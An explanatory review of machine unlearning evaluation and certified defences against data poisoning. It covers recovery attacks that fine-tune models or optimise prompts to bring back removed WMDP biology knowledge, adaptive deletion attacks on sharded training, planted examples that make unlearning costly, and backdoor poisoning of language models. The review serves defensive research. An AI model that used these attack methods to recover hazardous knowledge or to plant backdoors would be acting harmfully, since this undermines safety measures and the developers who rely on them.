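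Jia and colleagues had no reference model retrained without the forget set, which would have shown how likely the generated sentences should be after perfect removal. Fine-tuning on one fantasy novel probably makes many generic fantasy sentences more likely, and a model that had read only other fantasy novels might find them just as likely. The results show that a good score on the forget set doesn't carry over to related text, but not how much of the gap is knowledge the model should have lost.

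### When the test supplies the answer

Recovery tests try to recover forgotten answers, either by fine-tuning the unlearned model or by searching for a prompt that works. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a model scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions after unlearning with RMU. Fine-tuning on just five examples from the retain set raised the score to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five examples of general biology could hardly have taught the model so many answers, so most of the knowledge must have survived.

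A recovery test can also teach a model the knowledge that the test is meant to detect. Feng and colleagues wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it had never seen the information needed to answer them. TOFU must therefore contain patterns that help a model guess. Perhaps an author's name hints at a birthplace, or the right answers share a style. If an unlearned model improved in the same way, an evaluator might wrongly conclude that it still held the facts it was meant to forget.

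Searching for a prompt raises a similar problem. One attack places an optimised string of 100 tokens before every question and achieves nearly 55% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Feng and colleagues calculate that writing down that share of the answers takes about

1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits,

while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. The string could therefore contain the answers instead of bringing them out of the model.

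This shows only that the string has room for the answers. The attackers optimised it on fewer than ten questions, which is very little to learn the answers to 1,300 from. To illustrate the danger, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, then optimised a string on that model using seven of the questions. Placing this string before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge. But the original model had not unlearned anything, so the string may have helped it use knowledge it already had.

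Random birthdays avoid much of this ambiguity. In Deeb and Roger's retraining test, the evaluator has a model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tunes it on some of them and then asks about the others. If the model unlearned 100 random birth years and was fine-tuned on 80 of them, those 80 contain no information about the other 20. If it now answers the 20 better than chance, it must have kept some trace of them. With TOFU, the same improvement could come from patterns that the invented authors share. The evaluator can check for this by fine-tuning a model that never saw the forgotten authors on the same facts. This control is easy to run with invented facts but takes a great deal of compute with WMDP.

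A recovered score may also overstate how much useful knowledge has returned. A small 2026 experiment used six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, a model that originally scored 73.2% on the biology questions. For the version made with RMU, removing one direction from the model's internal activations raised accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9%. The experimenter then read what the model wrote when its answer changed from wrong to right. The reasoning supported the answer in only 40% of these cases, and in 47% for a variant of RMU. The rest contained contradictory reasoning or text that didn't support the answer.

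Even among answers that had been correct all along, the reasoning supported only 63% and 60% in the same two models. Much of the incoherence therefore came from the damage done by unlearning, not from false recovery. The samples were small, so the difference between 40% and 63% is only a rough estimate of how many recovered answers were false alarms.

The same experiment shows why evaluators should measure general ability alongside recovery. Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems raised the RMU model's accuracy on the biology questions from 28.1% to 69.5%, while its general-knowledge score fell slightly. Mathematics problems can't teach biology, so this is strong evidence that the knowledge was still there. A model unlearned by combining gradient ascent with training on retained text also improved on the biology questions, from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its general-knowledge score rose too,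 from 24.9% to 54.7%. Unlearning had left that model unable to answer almost anything, so the fine-tuning may mostly have repaired its ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

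## Do formal guarantees cover data chosen by an adversary?

Formal guarantees can cover data chosen by an adversary, but many proofs rely on assumptions that an adversary can break. An adversary may also be able to do damage without breaking the guarantee. For example, a proof that an unlearned model matches the retrained reference doesn't limit how much compute unlearning takes, or show that the reference is a good model.

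### The definition

Let U be an unlearning method, and let A, D and S again be the training procedure, the training data and the forget set. In the version that Georgiev and colleagues use, U performs *(ε, δ)-approximate unlearning* if, for every forget set S and every set of models O,

Pr[U(A(D), S) ∈ O] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[A(D ∖ S) ∈ O] + δ,

and the same is true with the two probabilities swapped.

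The set O stands for any property a model might have, such as labelling one particular photograph correctly. Suppose δ is zero. If ε is 0.1 and 20% of retrained models have the property, at most 22.1% of unlearned models can have it. If ε is 1, someone given either an unlearned or a retrained model, with equal probability, can correctly tell which it is at most 73% of the time. Sarmasarkar and colleagues estimated this same ε in the audit described earlier. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) explains δ as a small allowance for breaking the ε limit on certain unlikely events.

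The definition applies to every forget set, including a random sample, a whole class or 500 patched images. If a method meets the definition, the guarantee holds no matter who chose the data, provided that all the data to be removed is in the forget set.

To meet the definition, a developer typically moves the parameters towards the retrained model, calculates an upper bound Δ on the remaining distance, and hides that distance with random noise of standard deviation

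σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) ÷ ε.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise σ is about 4.8 times the bound Δ, so a looser bound means a noisier model. In *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, Guo and Cao (2026) argue that existing methods based on the Newton step implicitly assume a randomly drawn forget set. They tested biased deletions on CIFAR-10 with a three-layer network. The existing method's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 9.28 points below the retrained model's. Their own method, which takes several smaller steps and checks each one, was 3.15 points below.

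The older method's gap grew as the deletions became more biased, but a membership test gave similar results for both methods. The bias therefore seems to have made the model less accurate without leaving more evidence of the deleted data. However, Guo and Cao had set one of the older method's constants high enough for the method's assumptions to hold. A developer who set that constant too low could lose the guarantee as well.

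### Requests that respond to the model

People may ask for deletion because of what a released model reveals about them. Their requests then depend on the random choices made in training, but many proofs assume that requests are independent of those choices. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) shows that such *adaptive* requests can break a guarantee that is perfect for requests fixed in advance.

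SISA randomly splits the training data into *shards*, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. If the deletion requests are fixed in advance, the guarantee is exact (ε and δ are both zero), because removing an example from a random split leaves a random split of the remaining data.

Suppose 1,200 training examples are made up of 600 identical pairs and split into three shards. The model trained on each shard memorises it and answers "don't know" to everything else. The models' vote is right when the two copies of an example are in different shards, which is true of about 400 pairs.

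1. The attacker queries the system and finds the 400 pairs it labels correctly.
2. The attacker requests the deletion of all 800 of those examples.
3. In each of the 200 remaining pairs, both copies are in the same shard. One model knows the label and two don't, so the system gets all 400 remaining examples wrong.

A system retrained from scratch would use a new split of the remaining data and get about 267 of the 400 right. Unlearning therefore almost certainly produces a system that gets everything wrong, while retraining almost never does, so no finite ε can satisfy the definition unless δ is large.

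Gupta and colleagues also attacked real networks trained on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it, then deleted the images assigned to half of the shards. Comparing the accuracy of the models from the two halves after the deletion showed that the developer had not fully retrained.

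Their remedy is to hide the random split with *differential privacy*, which adds randomness to published answers to limit what they reveal. It usually protects the training data, but here it protects the choice of shards. They prove that a method with a guarantee for fixed requests then also has one for adaptive requests, with somewhat weaker parameters. Each answer uses up part of a privacy budget, and the developer has to retrain everything once the number of answers exceeds

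b² ÷ (8c² ln(1/δ)),

where b is the total budget, c is the privacy cost of one answer, and δ is the privacy guarantee's own small allowance for failure. With b = 0.5, c = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001, that is about 2,260 answers, which a popular service could give in seconds. Gupta and colleagues concede that their theorems won't give useful parameters in most realistic settings. In their experiments, modest noise during training did stop the attack, but other attacks might still work.

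Gupta and colleagues note that adaptive requests can't exploit a method that uses no randomness, or one that draws its randomness only after the request arrives.

### Harm from perfect unlearning

Retraining from scratch after every request satisfies the definition exactly, even for adaptive requests, but the requests can still make the model much less accurate. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, trained networks on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and deleted 9,000 of the images in batches of 1,000. Test accuracy ended at 83.2% when they chose the images at random. It ended at 81.6% when they ranked the images once, at the start, by estimated contribution to accuracy and deleted the highest-ranked first. When they recalculated the ranking after every batch, accuracy fell to 62.7%.

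Cianfarani and Cohen prove that, if the developer retrains from scratch, an attacker with the full dataset and unlimited compute could work out the most damaging set at the start, without seeing the updated models. The 19-point difference between the two rankings therefore doesn't show that an attacker needs to see those models. Recalculating the ranking probably helps because an image becomes more valuable as its near-duplicates disappear, and a ranking made at the start doesn't reflect that change.

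When SCRUB replaced retraining, accuracy fell only slightly or not at all. Cianfarani and Cohen suggest that SCRUB may resist adaptive requests better. But if the retrained reference model loses accuracy and the unlearned model doesn't, the unlearned model doesn't match the reference.

Perfect retraining can also expose people who never asked for deletion. Suppose a firm publishes its employees' median salary and updates it after each deletion. Someone who has planted several very low entries can withdraw them one at a time and learn about other people's salaries from the rising median. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that, for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct nearly all the training data, under any definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies.

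### Planting data that are expensive to remove

An attacker can also leave the guarantee intact but increase the computation needed to maintain it. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) demonstrates such an attack on a certified method for logistic regression. The method handles each deletion with a quick update based on influence functions and keeps a running upper bound on the accumulated error. When the bound passes a threshold, the developer retrains from scratch, which takes about 1,000 times as long as an update.

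The attackers contribute slightly altered examples with correct labels, then ask for those examples to be deleted. They choose the alterations to raise the error bound as much as possible. The table shows the average number of deletion requests the method handled before it had to retrain.

| Dataset | Ordinary examples | Planted examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| MNIST, threes and eights only | 132 | 8.15 |
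| Fashion-MNIST | 119 | 38.9 |
| Sensor recordings of human activity | 42.2 | 8.95 |

For the threes and eights, these figures imply the method is about 117 times as fast as retraining after every request when the examples are ordinary, but only about nine times as fast when they are planted. In one setting with less noise, every planted example triggered retraining, so the method saved no retraining at all. Test accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points on any of the four datasets, so the developer would not have noticed the attack by checking it.

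The attack worked about as well when the attackers had only similar data instead of the developer's own. Stronger regularisation makes the model less sensitive to individual examples. On the threes and eights, it let the method handle 512 planted examples between retrainings but lowered accuracy by about three points. A method with a fixed running time would avoid the slowdown, but Marchant and colleagues warn that the attack might then prevent proper deletion or make the model unpredictable.

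Even without an attacker, methods based on fine-tuning lose performance or need more compute as deletion requests accumulate, as Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) note in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*. They prove that their own method keeps the loss of performance bounded with a fixed amount of fine-tuning per deletion. The proof covers strongly convex models, such as regularised logistic regression, and assumes that successive requests are independent.

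### Random and adversarial corruption

We can compare random and adversarial corruption using a simple example from robust statistics, the study of estimates that tolerate bad data. Suppose we estimate the centre of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by taking the median of n measurements, of which a small number k are corrupt.

If the corrupt values are equally likely to be too high or too low, they roughly cancel out. The median is then off only by ordinary sampling error, about 1.25σ/√n. An adversary would instead place all k values far above the rest. Half of all n values still lie below the median, but those are now all genuine, so the share of genuine values below it rises from ½ to

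½ ÷ (1 − k/n) ≈ ½ + k/(2n).

The normal curve has a height of about 0.4/σ near its centre, so the median moves up by

k/(2n) ÷ (0.4/σ) = 1.25σk/n,

which is k/√n times the sampling error. With 500 corrupt values among 50,000, that is 2.2 times. If the corrupt share stays at 1% but the dataset grows to five million, it is 22 times. Collecting more data reduces the effect of random errors, but not the effect of an adversary who controls a fixed share of the data.

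If the adversary instead controls a fixed number of values, more data reduces the harm. More data didn't stop the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, probably because clean documents contain almost nothing about the trigger, whereas every genuine measurement helps to locate the median.

### Limiting each example to one vote

A single planted value, however extreme, can shift the median of a dataset only slightly, but it can shift the mean by any amount. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) similarly limits the influence of each training example on a classifier.

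DPA assigns each example to one of k groups, using a rule that depends only on the example itself. It trains one model on each group, and the models vote. Adding or removing an example changes one group, and therefore at most one vote. If n<sub>1</sub> models vote for the winning class and n<sub>2</sub> for the runner-up, the prediction can't change until the number of additions and removals exceeds

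(n<sub>1</sub> − n<sub>2</sub>) ÷ 2, rounded down,

with 1 subtracted from the difference first if the runner-up would win a tie.

Suppose 30 of 50 models label a photograph "dog", 12 label it "cat", and ties go to "cat". The certificate is (30 − 12 − 1) ÷ 2, which is 8.5 and rounds down to 8. If eight poisoned images each turn a "dog" vote into a "cat" vote, "dog" still wins by 22 to 20. A ninth ties the vote at 21 to 21, and "cat" wins. Altering an existing image counts as one removal and one addition, so this certificate covers four altered images.

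Unlike an unlearning certificate, this certificate doesn't require a list of the poisoned examples. The developer can compute it from a model trained on poisoned data. If the amount of poison is within the limit, the certificate shows that training on the clean data would have given the same answer. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), this protection extends to backdoors if the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained without poison. A natural trigger, like the tennis ball two sections earlier, violates that assumption.

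The protection greatly reduces accuracy because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The last column of the table shows how many additions or removals the system can withstand while labelling at least half of the test images correctly.

| Dataset | Number of models | Accuracy without poison | Certified for half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
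| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | not reached |

DPA lowers accuracy to 70%, compared with about 90% or more for the retrained CIFAR-10 networks in earlier sections. For a typical image, it guarantees protection against only four alterations, whereas the patch attack altered 500 images. Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn visual features from all the images. A variant for this case, using 1,000 models, was 89.02% accurate and withstood 392 changed labels.

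*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger certificates by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is right, there may not be much room for further improvement, because DPA is within a constant factor of that limit when its individual models learn from as little data as possible.

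### Larger models

Certified unlearning is mostly limited to small models. Georgiev and colleagues observe that provable methods for neural networks tend to lower accuracy significantly or require major changes to training. Researchers have applied certified poisoning defences to small language models. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 groups and fine-tuned a separate copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. To change which tool the system calls for the typical request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data.

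The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, so the certificate often protects a wrong answer. The model without fine-tuning chose the right tool 40% of the time. Running all 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Training only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the typical certificate to 163 examples.

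Guarantees for longer text are weaker, because changing one word can change everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker also trained groups of 20 models, with one to four billion parameters, on human preferences between answers. With plain voting and one poisoned example, the guarantee covered only about the first six tokens of an answer, on average. With nine poisoned examples, it covered less than one token. It is easier to guarantee that the models won't give one particular harmful answer than that their answer won't change at all, and a certificate of the first kind still covered eight or nine tokens with nine poisoned examples.

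Voting can work much better in practice than its certificate guarantees. In one test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with an existing attack, which succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.73% of the time against 20 voting models. However, the attack wasn't designed to defeat voting.

These certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning. All 500 copies of the tool-using model start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining could affect every vote. To extend the guarantee to pretraining, a developer would have to pretrain hundreds of separate models, each on a fraction of the data.
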